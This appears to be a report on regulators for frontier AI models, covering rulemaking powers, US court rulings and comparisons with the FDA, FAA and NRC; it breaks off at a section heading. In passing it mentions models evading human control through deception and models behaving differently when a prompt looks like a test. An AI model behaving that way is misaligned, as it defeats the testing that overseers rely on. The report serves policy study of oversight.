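# Regulators for AI safety: their mandates, their powers to make rules, and how they compare with sector regulators

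## What a regulator for AI models would do, and the powers it might hold

A regulator for AI models is a public body that tests or oversees the most capable AI systems, somewhat as other bodies oversee drugs, aircraft, nuclear plants and securities brokers. Several governments have created such a body since 2023, and others are debating whether to. Some offices only publish advice and test models that companies volunteer, while others can write rules for a whole industry or order a product off the market.

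The models in question are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Laws often identify them by training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model, written as a power of ten (such as 10^26). Governments worry because these models are dual-use, meaning their abilities serve ordinary purposes but could also help someone cause serious harm. For example, a model that is good at finding software vulnerabilities can help engineers fix them and attackers exploit them.

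The United States officially defined a "dual-use foundation model" in an executive order that President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in 2025. The U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) quotes the definition. A model had to be trained on broad data, contain at least tens of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it), work across many contexts, and perform well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The definition's examples of such tasks were helping non-experts to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and evading human control through deception. A model also qualified if someone could easily modify it to perform that well, so adding a safeguard that users knew how to remove would hardly have exempted it.

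### One model, many industries

Developers first train a language model on a huge body of text, usually to predict the next word or part of a word. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, point out that this training produces surprisingly broad abilities, and that developers then make the model widely available through chatbots, through interfaces on which other firms build products, or by publishing it outright. A hospital, a bank and a power company may all run software on the same model, so a flaw in it could affect all three.

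Each existing agency oversees only some uses of AI. Sharma and Rozenshtein (2024), in *Regulatory Approaches to AI Liability*, give the example of the US Federal Communications Commission, which might have authority over AI in telecommunications but has none over AI in health care or finance. They nonetheless thought that a single agency for all of AI would have serious drawbacks, and they did not expect one soon. Their objection is stronger against a body that would govern every use of AI than against one that would examine only the models, before they spread into products, and leave hospitals and banks to the agencies that already oversee them.

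Those agencies would still have plenty to do, because the model is only part of the risk. Serious harm usually requires a chain of tasks, as the U.S. AI Safety Institute notes, and a model may help with only some of them. Someone trying to make a chemical weapon still needs materials and equipment, and controls on those materials may matter more than anything done to the model.

### Security, reliability and safety

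People often use "safe" for three different properties, and a regulator has to test for each in a different way.

Security is resistance to theft and attack. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US standards agency NIST, describes a secure system as one whose protections prevent unauthorised access and use. Meta's LLaMA model is a clear example of failure. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for access to the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Within a week, according to Anderljung and colleagues, users had posted them on several websites in breach of the terms. This was a leak, not a break-in, but a developer cannot get the copies back after such a leak.

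Reliability means working consistently and as claimed. A New York City government chatbot that gave businesses illegal advice was unreliable, and it is one of the cases that led Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues to measure reliability separately from ability in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026). One of their twelve metrics, the consistency score, is based on *p*, the share of runs that succeed when an agent repeats a task many times. The score is (2*p* − 1)², averaged over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds half the time scores 0, and one that succeeds nine times in ten scores only 0.64. They tested 15 models, released over 24 months, on two benchmarks and found that large gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability.

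Safety means not causing harm. Researchers once asked a drug-discovery system to look for the most toxic molecules it could find, and it produced more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons and new compounds that it predicted to be at least as deadly. Anderljung and colleagues, who describe the case, note that this was a narrow system and not a general-purpose model. The case still shows how the three properties differ, because nobody had stolen the system and it reliably did what its users asked, yet its output could be used to cause harm.

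Average scores can also hide safety problems. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1% would get an excellent average. (They use "safety" more narrowly, to mean how bad an agent's failures are, but the point still applies.) A regulator that asked developers only for average test scores would miss the rare catastrophic failures it exists to catch.

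### The powers, from weakest to strongest

Regulators in other industries hold most of the powers that an AI regulator might want. In rough order of strength they are:

1. Publishing guidance. NIST's framework for managing AI risk is voluntary, and a company that ignores it breaks no law.
2. Testing by consent. Under a US executive order of June 2, 2026, developers can choose to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026).
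3. Demanding information. The US Federal Trade Commission can use its investigative powers to examine the data on which a company trained its AI, as Sharma and Rozenshtein describe.
4. Making binding rules. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission defines by regulation which defects create a "substantial safety hazard" that companies must report, an example that appears in the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024).
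5. Approving products or licensing firms. A company may sell a drug only after proper testing, and a European bank needs a licence to operate at all; both examples come from Anderljung and colleagues, as do the two that follow.
6. Ordering changes or withdrawal. The US Securities and Exchange Commission can revoke a company's registration, which in effect ends public trading in its stock.
7. Imposing penalties. Financial supervisors in the US and the EU punish insider trading and publish the offenders' names.

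The order is only approximate. A rich company may fear a withdrawal order far more than a fine. A body that holds one power also does not automatically hold the weaker ones. This matters because the strong powers depend on the third, since an office that cannot demand documents will seldom know whom to fine. Guidance can carry more weight than its legal status suggests, because companies often adopt a recognised standard voluntarily.

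The sharpest distinction in the list is between the fourth power, making rules, and the fifth, pre-market approval. A developer subject to a rule may release a model and answer for it later, but one subject to pre-market approval must wait until the regulator has reviewed evidence and agreed. The June 2026 order stops well short of pre-market approval. Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* (2026) emphasises that the order expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements.

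A regulator could require approval before a developer releases a model, or earlier, before the developer trains it. Anderljung and colleagues give two reasons for starting early: thieves can take a model before its release, and companies often use a model internally, or let outside workers test it, long before the public sees it. But they thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities, where other approaches looked inadequate, and that it might be excessive for the systems of 2023.

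In the United States, a compulsory licence would also have to withstand legal challenges. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect that it could. They think the constitutional protection of free speech probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights, and that even if it extended further, judges would likely accept an approval scheme with proper procedures. They see the ordinary law on how agencies make rules as the larger obstacle.

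### How a US agency makes a binding rule

An American agency can make rules only if Congress has given it the power to do so. The Congressional Research Service's *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026) describes the usual steps after that, most of which come from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946. The agency publishes a proposed rule in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily journal, and cites its legal authority. Anyone may then comment, typically for at least 30 days. The agency must review the comments and may change the proposal. It then publishes the final rule with its responses to the comments and a statement of the rule's basis and purpose. The rule normally takes effect at least 30 days later, and then binds companies as a statute would.

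People who object to a rule can sue, and a court may strike it down if the agency acted arbitrarily, exceeded its statutory authority, violated a constitutional right or skipped a required step. Congress can overturn a rule through a fast-track vote or forbid the agency to spend money on it. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews significant rules before publication, weighs their costs and benefits, and checks that they fit the President's policy.

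Since June 2026 the President has also had a blunter way to control independent agencies, which is to dismiss their heads without cause. Congress had allowed the President to dismiss the heads of some agencies only for cause. In *Trump v. Slaughter* the Supreme Court held, by six votes to three according to the National Constitution Center's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, that this protection was unconstitutional for members of the Federal Trade Commission. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) explains that the same reasoning lets the President dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will. A new AI commission would probably have little real independence from the President, even if its members had fixed terms.

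Mark and Scher fear that the procedure is too slow for AI, given how fast the models change. Sharma and Rozenshtein count speed among the advantages of agencies, but they are comparing agencies with Congress. An agency can easily be faster than Congress and still be slower than an AI company. The fixed waiting periods alone take about two months, and drafting the rule, White House review and answering comments add to that.

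An agency may issue a rule without notice and comment if it has "good cause" to find them impracticable, unnecessary or contrary to the public interest, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025). Agencies do issue important rules without prior notice. GAO, the audit office of Congress, reviewed 116 such major "interim final" rules from 2013 to 2025. An AI regulator that learned of an imminent danger would presumably try to do the same. Agencies can also move quickly to remove regulations. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026) describes tactics that do so with immediate effect, before any court can review them.

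A European Union law can empower the European Commission, the EU's executive, to adopt delegated acts and implementing acts. Delegated acts supplement or amend non-essential parts of the law, and the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block them. Implementing acts set uniform conditions for applying the law, and a committee of national representatives usually oversees their adoption.

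### What *Loper Bright* changed

Even statutes that Congress drafts carefully contain vague words, and from 1984 until 2024 federal agencies often decided what those words meant. Under the *Chevron* doctrine, a judge first asked whether Congress had settled the precise question. If the statute was silent or ambiguous, the judge had to accept any permissible reading by the agency, even one the judge would not have chosen. The doctrine took its name from a dispute over whether the Environmental Protection Agency could treat all the polluting equipment in one industrial grouping as a single "stationary source".

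In *Loper Bright* the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron*. Judges must now decide the best reading of a statute themselves. They may let the agency's experience persuade them, but they may not defer to the agency merely because the statute is ambiguous. Courts still review an agency's factual findings and policy choices more leniently.

Two paragraphs of the ruling leave agencies sizeable discretion. Hickman and Wildermuth (2025) observe that some scholars took those paragraphs to allow agencies more room than the rest of the opinion suggests. Sometimes the best reading of a statute is that Congress wanted the agency to decide. Congress may have told the agency to define a term, as with the nuclear defects that companies must report, or to "fill up the details" of a scheme. It may also have used an elastic word such as "appropriate" or "reasonable". In those cases the court only marks the boundaries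 of the agency's discretion and checks that the agency reasoned properly within them.

Early results suggest that this opening matters a lot. *Loper in Practice in the Lower Courts*, from the Center for Progressive Reform, which campaigns for stronger regulation, counted 91 lower-court cases from the first 14 months. Courts agreed with the agency's reading in 52 of them, or 57%, compared with about 77% in an earlier study of cases under *Chevron*. Agencies won 16 of the 18 cases in which the court found that Congress had granted discretion, but only 4 of the 19 in which it found the statute unambiguous. These last two figures somewhat overstate the effect, since a judge who has found a grant of discretion is already likely to uphold the rule. But lawyers who challenge agencies have reached the same conclusion. *A Bright Spot for Lawyers Seeking to Build on Loper Bright* (Walker and Corcoran,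 2026) advises them to argue first that a generic grant of authority confers no discretion to interpret anything, and then to hold the agency to the particular terms that Congress told it to define.

An AI regulator's power to decide which models its law covers depends on how the statute is drafted. Suppose a statute covers "frontier models", leaves the term undefined, and adds a general clause that lets an office issue rules. A developer could argue that its model falls outside the best reading of the term, and a judge with no technical staff would decide. If the statute covered "frontier models, as the office defines them by rule", the developer would have a much weaker argument. The Congressional Research Service's *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo and the Future of Agency Interpretations* (2024) lists more express delegations of this kind as one way Congress might respond to the ruling.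 Relying on an old statute that wasn't written for AI looks even riskier, because courts also want clear authorisation from Congress before an agency settles a "major question" of policy. Mark and Scher conclude that an approval scheme for AI models would need new legislation.

### The 2023 proposal and what it left open

In July 2023, Anderljung and colleagues published an early and influential proposal for a dedicated regime for frontier models. Some of them worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which the regime would cover, and others at universities and research institutes. They started from three difficulties: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a deployed model, and models spread quickly. They proposed three building blocks to address these difficulties.

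The first block was standard-setting, in which developers, academics, safety experts and consumer representatives would work out what a careful developer does. Governments could later turn these standards into law. The second was registration and reporting, so that regulators could see what companies were building. Audits and whistleblower protection could be added. The third was enforcement, with options ranging from voluntary certification, which the authors thought insufficient by itself, to a supervisory authority with the power to fine, and then to licences.

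The proposal was a sketch. Its definition of a frontier model was, by its own admission, too imprecise for a regulator to use, and it left open which agency, new or old, should do the work. Governments have since given very different answers, which can be compared by asking the same questions about each body. What is its purpose? Can it make binding rules, or only advise? What can it inspect, and does it need the developer's permission? Must a developer get its approval before releasing a model? Can it order a developer to change or withdraw a model already in use, and what penalties can it impose if the developer refuses? Who funds it, given that AI companies can outbid almost any government for the staff it needs? Where can a developer appeal its decisions, and who else can overrule it?

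## How drug, aircraft and nuclear regulators use their powers

People who want a strong AI regulator often point to three American agencies: the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). All three have pre-market approval power, but they use it differently. The FDA mostly judges evidence that companies send it. The FAA lets manufacturers' employees do much of the checking on its behalf. The NRC keeps its own inspectors at every operating nuclear power plant.

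### The FDA: from the first trial to withdrawal

Congress gave the FDA its two main tests for new drugs after disasters. In 1937 a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent killed about 100 Americans, and from 1938 a company had to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. Then thalidomide caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States, and Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris Amendments in 1962. Since then, according to the FDA's *Drug Development and Review Definitions*, a company must also show that the drug works for its intended use and that its benefits outweigh its known risks.

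The FDA's control begins before any patient takes a drug. Federal law bans shipping an unapproved drug across state lines, so a company that wants to test one on people applies for an exemption. It sends the FDA the results of animal tests, details of how it makes the drug, and a plan for the trial. The drug provisions of *Title 21—Food and Drugs* of the U.S. Code allow the trial to begin 30 days after the FDA receives this material. The FDA can stop a trial at any time with a "clinical hold" if the drug poses an unreasonable risk to the participants. It must give its reasons in writing, and if the company asks for the hold to be lifted, the FDA must answer within 30 days.

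If the FDA does nothing, a company can start a trial but cannot start selling. The difference makes sense because a trial exposes a limited number of informed volunteers under supervision. An AI regulator could draw a similar line between a small test release and a general one.

To get a drug approved, a company needs "substantial evidence" that it works, from adequate and well-controlled investigations. In practice this means trials with a proper comparison group and with ways of choosing patients and measuring results that limit bias. For decades the FDA normally expected two such trials. In February 2026 two senior officials announced that one would usually be enough. Former FDA leaders raised concerns about how the agency had developed and announced the policy, as Al-Faruque (2026) reported in *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*. According to Arnold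 & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), draft guidance that the FDA published in June would make the usual route a single trial plus "confirmatory evidence", such as results for a closely related disease or from similar drugs. The statute already permitted this, so the change required no action by Congress, which shows that an agency applying a broad legal standard can make approval much easier or harder on its own.

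The FDA's draft also discusses how strong the statistics must be. The usual threshold is a one-sided p-value of 0.025, which means that a useless drug has at most a 2.5% chance of passing a trial by luck. Two independent trials cut that chance to 0.025 × 0.025, or 1 in 1,600. How much the second trial matters depends on how many candidate drugs work. Suppose one candidate in ten works and a trial detects a working drug 90% of the time. Out of 1,000 candidates, 90 good drugs and about 22 useless ones pass a single trial, so about a fifth of the drugs that pass are useless. If half the candidates work, that share falls below 3%. Arnold & Porter explain that the FDA accepts this logic. It warns that the usual threshold may be too lax for a drug that seemed unlikely to work, and it may accept weaker statistics where other evidence is strong.

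The FDA has 60 days after receiving an application to decide whether it is complete enough to review. The statute gives the agency 180 days to make a decision, which it and the company can agree to extend. The FDA's own goals have been ten months for a standard drug and six for a priority one. Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Median Review Time Remains Less Than One Year* gives a median of 11.7 months from submission to approval for novel products in 2024. Under a new voucher scheme for national priorities, the target is one or two months. Frontier developers often release new models within months of each other, so a model could fall behind the frontier before a ten-month review ended, even if the review finished on time.

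The FDA's drug centre approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, according to the FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026). It met its target date for 44 of them and approved 39 (85%) in the first round of review. That percentage overstates the first-round approval rate for all applications, because it leaves out every drug that the FDA turned down and has not yet approved. The FDA's *Performance Report to Congress* counts all the applications filed in the 2024 fiscal year, over a wider range of products, and gives preliminary first-round approval rates of 76% for priority applications and 68% for standard ones, so the agency does send back a sizeable minority.

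Industry fees supply about 73% of the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) budget for human drugs in the 2026 fiscal year, or $1,813 million of $2,498 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) Budget* (2026). They supply about 52% of the whole agency's budget. Congress first authorised the drug fees in 1992 and renews them every five years, after the FDA has discussed its performance goals with the industry, patients and others. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the power of large technology companies, objects that this arrangement makes the FDA answerable to the firms it reviews.

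Drug companies' fees have helped the FDA decide much faster. By law, the fees must add to Congress's funding rather than replace it, and paying them does not buy a company a favourable decision. But the goals attached to the fees are mostly about speed, and missed deadlines are easy to count, while a bad approval may take years to come to light. An AI office that depended on developers' fees would face the same pressure to decide quickly, and probably more of it, because only a handful of large developers would be paying.

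After approval, the manufacturer must keep records and report serious side effects. If it refuses to let the FDA see those records, the FDA can withdraw the drug for that alone. The FDA can also withdraw a drug when new evidence shows that the drug is unsafe or casts doubt on whether it works, but must first offer the company a hearing, which can be slow. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature birth, on preliminary evidence. A larger trial in 2019 failed to confirm the benefit. The agency's drug centre proposed withdrawal in October 2020, and the FDA made its final decision in April 2023.

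If a drug poses an "imminent hazard to the public health", the health secretary, a member of the President's cabinet, can suspend its approval immediately and hold an expedited hearing afterwards. The secretary cannot delegate this power to FDA officials. A company has 60 days to challenge a refusal or withdrawal of approval in a federal court of appeals. The court must accept the agency's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them, and the order stays in force during the appeal unless the court suspends it.

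### The FAA: checks by the manufacturer's own staff

An aircraft manufacturer needs three approvals from the FAA. A type certificate covers the design, a production certificate covers the manufacturer's ability to build copies of it, and an airworthiness certificate covers each aircraft. To get a type certificate, the manufacturer first agrees with the FAA on which safety standards apply and how it will show that the design meets them. It then carries out the analysis, laboratory tests and flight tests, which take years.

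One standard for large passenger aircraft requires any failure that would prevent safe flight and landing to be "extremely improbable". In its guidance, the FAA interprets this as a chance of roughly one in a billion per flight hour. No test programme could demonstrate that directly, because a billion hours is more than 100,000 years. Engineers instead calculate the figure from the failure rates of parts and the ways they can fail together. Its accuracy therefore depends on their assumptions, including what pilots will do when something breaks.

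The FAA has too few engineers to check all this itself. Federal law allows it to delegate examination, testing and the issuing of certificates to qualified private people. Since 2009 Boeing has held an "organization designation authorization", under which its employees make many of the findings that FAA staff would otherwise make. These employees act for the FAA, but Boeing pays and manages them. (Securities brokers answer instead to FINRA, a separate body that the industry funds.) Delegation went wrong at Boeing, which is relevant to AI because AI developers also employ many of the people who best understand their models, and Anthropic has proposed an FAA-style regime for them.

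The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967, and approved the 737 MAX in 2017 as an amendment to that certificate. Larger engines changed the way the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The software relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. False readings triggered MCAS repeatedly on a flight in Indonesia in October 2018 and on another in Ethiopia in March 2019. The pilots could not recover, and both aircraft crashed, killing all 346 people on board.

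Boeing had made MCAS considerably more powerful late in development, and key people at the FAA did not know. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently. The House transportation committee's 2020 report on the MAX also described a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which about four in ten respondents who acted for the FAA said they had felt undue pressure.

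Delegation was only part of the problem. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. As a result, the FAA's report on pilot training did not mention the software, and neither did US airlines' manuals. Boeing could have misled a better-staffed FAA too, but FAA engineers who had worked closely on MCAS would have had a much better chance of noticing that Boeing's description was out of date.

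The FAA was also slow to ground the MAX, though it clearly had the power to do so. After the first crash, it told airlines how pilots should respond to the fault. In December 2018, its staff estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. It grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, when China and the European Union had already done so.

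Congress responded in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which keeps delegation but reduces manufacturers' control over it. The FAA must now approve each employee a manufacturer chooses to act on the agency's behalf, and managers may not interfere with those employees' work. The FAA must also independently check the manufacturer's assumptions about human behaviour before delegating findings on a critical new design feature. Manufacturers must also disclose safety-critical information, including details of any system that moves the flight controls without the pilots' input.

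The FAA can also delegate less to a company it no longer trusts. In 2019 it stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for individual MAX aircraft. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a MAX in flight because workers had not refitted its bolts, and the FAA capped Boeing's production. The FAA began letting Boeing issue some of these certificates again only in September 2025. An AI regulator that relied on developers' own testers would need a similar power to take the work back, and enough staff to do it.

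### The NRC: licences, resident inspectors and shutdown orders

A company needs the NRC's permission both to build a nuclear plant and to run it, and can apply for the two separately or together. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the NRC must find that the plant will provide "adequate protection" of public health and safety. This standard does not require zero risk. Congress did not define it, so the NRC does so through its regulations and licensing decisions. A federal appeals court held in 1987 that the NRC may not consider cost when deciding what adequate protection requires, but may consider it when deciding whether to require additional protection. A law on frontier models could use the same two levels, with a minimum that developers must meet regardless of cost and a cost-benefit test for any further requirements.

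The NRC normally stations at least two full-time resident inspectors at each operating site, and they can observe almost any activity unannounced. The programme began in 1978 and was expanded after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The NRC limits how long inspectors stay at one plant so that they do not grow too close to the people they oversee. The equivalent for AI would be government engineers working in a developer's offices, with access to its training runs and internal tests. They could see a dangerous ability months before any release. They would also see valuable trade secrets, so the government would have to guard against leaks and against inspectors leaving for rival companies.

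The NRC can order a plant to shut down immediately, as it did in 1987 at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. It was less firm with the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In late 2001 NRC staff suspected cracks in the equipment on top of the reactor vessel and drafted an order to close the plant for inspection by the end of the year. The owner objected, and the NRC agreed to wait until mid-February. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the reactor's pressurised water. The NRC's inspector general concluded that the agency had agreed to the delay largely to limit the owner's financial losses. Like the FAA with the MAX, the NRC had the legal power to act and enough information to worry, but it gave too much weight to the cost of stopping operations.

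The nuclear industry and many politicians have the opposite complaint, that the NRC is slow and too cautious. In May 2025 President Trump ordered it to set fixed deadlines of at most 18 months for deciding whether a new reactor can be built and operated, and at most one year for deciding whether an existing one can keep operating. The order also required the NRC to finish a wholesale revision of its regulations by November 2026.

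The President has meanwhile gained much more control over the Commission. A February 2025 order required independent agencies to submit their significant rules to the White House for review. In June 2025 the President dismissed an NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson, without giving a cause, although the statute allows removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The reasoning in *Trump v. Slaughter* a year later suggests that this protection is now weak. Commissioners who run out of time can still refuse a licence, but they will find that harder when the President who set the deadline can also dismiss them.

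The three agencies differ, too, in who pays for them and in where a company can appeal.

| | FDA (drugs) | FAA (aircraft) | NRC (reactors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main funding | Industry fees, plus money from Congress | Taxes on air travel, plus general federal funds | Fees from licence holders and applicants |
| Appeal against a suspension or withdrawal | Hearing in the health department, then a federal court | National Transportation Safety Board, then a federal court | Licensing board within the NRC, then the Commission and a federal court |
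| Leadership | One commissioner, with no fixed term | One administrator, with a five-year term | Five commissioners, with five-year terms |

### What these regimes rely on

Approval works in these industries because the regulator knows what the product is and what it is for, has established ways to test it, can learn from past failures, and can expect the product to stay the same after approval. Frontier models only partly meet each of these conditions.

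The FDA approves a drug for particular uses after weighing its benefits and risks for those patients. Doctors may prescribe it for other purposes, so the FDA's control over use is incomplete. But the developer of a frontier model cannot list all its uses, and no regulator could weigh the benefits to every programmer against the harm from every hacker. A regulator would have to ask a narrower question, such as whether the model, with its safeguards in place, gives real help to someone attacking a power grid. That question is manageable, and it is closer to the NRC's standard than to the FDA's.

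Deciding which companies to cover is also difficult. The AI Now Institute asks whether the "AI market" includes firms that build AI only for internal use. If it does, Walmart is an AI company. Many other firms build no AI but adapt systems they have bought.

Tests are a harder problem. A clinical trial measures a drug's average effect on a sample of patients, but a test for dangerous abilities has to find the most that a determined user could get out of a model, and users may discover a better method soon after the test. Some models also behave differently when a prompt looks like a test. Testers who obtain dangerous help from a model have shown that it can provide such help, but failing to obtain it is much weaker evidence that the model can't. A regulator could apply the FDA's reasoning about prior probability by demanding stronger evidence of safety for a model whose predecessor had come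 close to a dangerous threshold, and accepting less for one that was plainly weaker than models already in wide use.

The FAA and the FDA can learn a great deal from past failures, because aircraft make millions of flights and large numbers of patients take drugs. Severe nuclear accidents are too rare for nuclear regulators to do the same, which makes nuclear power the closest comparison for catastrophic risks from AI. Nuclear engineers estimate the chance of an accident by multiplying the probabilities of the smaller failures that would lead to it. Suppose that a dangerous fault occurs once in 100 years, and that two safety systems must both fail before it does harm. If each fails once in 1,000 attempts, independently of the other, the yearly risk is 0.01 × 0.001 × 0.001, or one in 100 million. But if a single cause, such as a flood, disables both systems once in 10,000 attempts, it alone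 adds a yearly risk of one in a million, 100 times the risk from independent failures.

AI developers also layer their safeguards, for example by training a model to refuse dangerous requests and then filtering its answers. The same calculation applies, but two of its inputs are missing. The first is how often each safeguard fails. Engineers have measured this for valves and pumps over decades of ordinary use, but people deliberately try to break AI safeguards and share the methods that work. The second is how often one trick will defeat both layers. A regulator could reasonably ask developers for this kind of analysis, but should not put much trust in the final number.

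AI companies most often fail to meet the last condition, a stable product. They update models after release, connect them to new tools and change their safeguards. If a developer has published the weights, anyone with the skill can alter the model. Gradual change can be risky even in a slow-moving industry. Half a century of amendments to the original 737 design led to the 737 MAX, which had software that its pilots had never heard of.

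In December 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve some changes to medical devices in advance, and in December 2024 the FDA published guidance on how this works for AI software. The manufacturer submits a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For example, a company whose software looks for strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from more types of scanner and commit to a minimum accuracy for the new version.

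Approving planned changes in advance would suit routine updates to a frontier model, such as a better filter for dangerous requests. It would not suit a new and more capable model, because a device manufacturer must know what it will change and stay broadly within the approved use, while AI developers often discover what a model can do only after training it. A regulator might adapt the idea by approving limits on test results instead of specific changes. The developer would repeat an agreed set of tests after every significant update and would need fresh approval only if a result crossed a limit. This would still depend on tests good enough to detect when a model had crossed a limit.

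### The gap between sector regulators

Sector regulators already deal with AI in their own fields. The FDA has authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI, many of which help doctors read scans. The FAA published a plan in 2024 that distinguishes AI that stops learning before it enters service from AI that keeps learning in operation. The agency is starting with the first kind. The AI Now Institute notes that the Federal Trade Commission applies its general law against unfair and deceptive practices to AI products.

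The powers of these regulators depend on what a product is used for, so none of them oversees a general-purpose model as a whole. In US law, software counts as a medical device if its maker intends it for purposes such as diagnosing or treating disease. A company that builds a diagnostic tool on a frontier model may therefore need the FDA's permission to sell it. The model's developer usually doesn't need permission to sell a general assistant if it makes no medical claims, even if millions of people ask the assistant about their symptoms. When the FDA examines the diagnostic tool, it has no reason to check whether the underlying model can write malware. The FAA would have no reason to check this in a cockpit system, nor would the NRC in reactor software.

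More staff would not give any of these agencies a mandate to examine the model itself. If Congress gave that job to a new body, AI Now expects that existing agencies would have to hand over or share some of their work.

### The search for a precedent

The idea of an "FDA for AI" goes back at least to 2017. The AI Now Institute's study of the FDA model collected the main versions, which come from people with very different interests. Legal scholar Andrew Tutt compared complex drugs with algorithms whose workings nobody can see. OpenAI head Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee in 2023 that a new agency should license AI projects above a certain scale of capability and be able to revoke the licences. Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who oppose licensing, called the idea a recipe for technological stagnation.

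AI Now attributes the FDA's strength to its control over which products enter the market. The largest AI companies can treat a fine as a business expense, but they could not ignore an agency that could keep their products off the market. Requiring approval also makes companies responsible for testing their products before release. However, AI Now worries that certification might become a formality, distract from laws that agencies can already enforce, and give the industry an opportunity to capture its regulator.

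AI Now also doubts that training compute is the right trigger. When it wrote, the 10^26 threshold in President Biden's executive order was just above the training compute of every model in use, and much of the risk depends on where people deploy a system. The point about deployment is right for harms such as biased hiring software, but it is weaker for help with cyberattacks, where the danger comes from the model's ability and the attacker chooses the setting.

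The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, looked for precedents more systematically. Its paper *AI-relevant regulatory precedents* (Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues, 2024) scores US federal agencies on five measures: how many restrictions they impose, how many of their staff hold doctorates, how heavily they have fined large companies, and how often their regulations mention assessing risk and assessing uncertainty. On a scale from 0 to 1, the Environmental Protection Agency scored highest with 1, followed by the Federal Reserve with 0.54. The average was 0.03. The NRC reached the 98th percentile, the FDA the 97th and the FAA the 96th.

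These scores are meant to show which agencies deserve closer study, not to endorse any agency's approach. Caution is wise, because three of the measures count words in regulations. The FDA scores zero on uncertainty, although judging uncertain evidence is a large part of its job. The NRC is only at the 48th percentile for enforcement, but that measure counts fines and ignores the agency's power to shut down a plant. Attention to rare but extreme risks may matter more for frontier models than anything else on the list, but the results for that measure were discarded as invalid. The most useful finding is probably that the usual comparisons leave out good candidates. The EPA, for instance, has long experience of setting limits on pollutants that may cause cancer.

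In May 2026 the comparison with drugs briefly looked like government policy. Kevin Hassett, director of the White House's National Economic Council, said the administration was studying an executive order under which companies would release future AI models only after they had been "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). He was talking about models that might create security vulnerabilities, when officials and companies were alarmed by Anthropic's Mythos. The comparison was loose, since the FDA decides whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks for a stated use, rather than proving that it is safe, and keeps monitoring the drug after approval.

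The technology industry and other parts of the White House resisted the idea, according to CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, and the order that the President signed in June left testing voluntary. In July Sriram Krishnan, the White House's outgoing AI adviser, ruled out formal licensing: "There will not be an FDA for AI." PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026) quoted the remark and relayed a *Financial Times* report that weeks earlier the government had forced Anthropic to pull its latest version of Mythos and held up an OpenAI release. The administration rejected the FDA's procedure but still intervened in much the way the FDA can. A drug company whose approval the health secretary suspends has a statutory right to prompt notice and an expedited hearing. Anthropic and OpenAI had no such protection because there was no comparable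 statute for AI models.

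## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation: testing without the power to make rules

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's main office for testing frontier models, has none of the powers that the FDA, the FAA and the NRC hold over products. It is a small unit of NIST, the standards agency inside the Commerce Department. It tests models when developers agree, and it writes guidance that they may ignore. When the government wanted to end foreign access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, CAISI had no power to order it, and the Commerce Secretary used export-control law instead.

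### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

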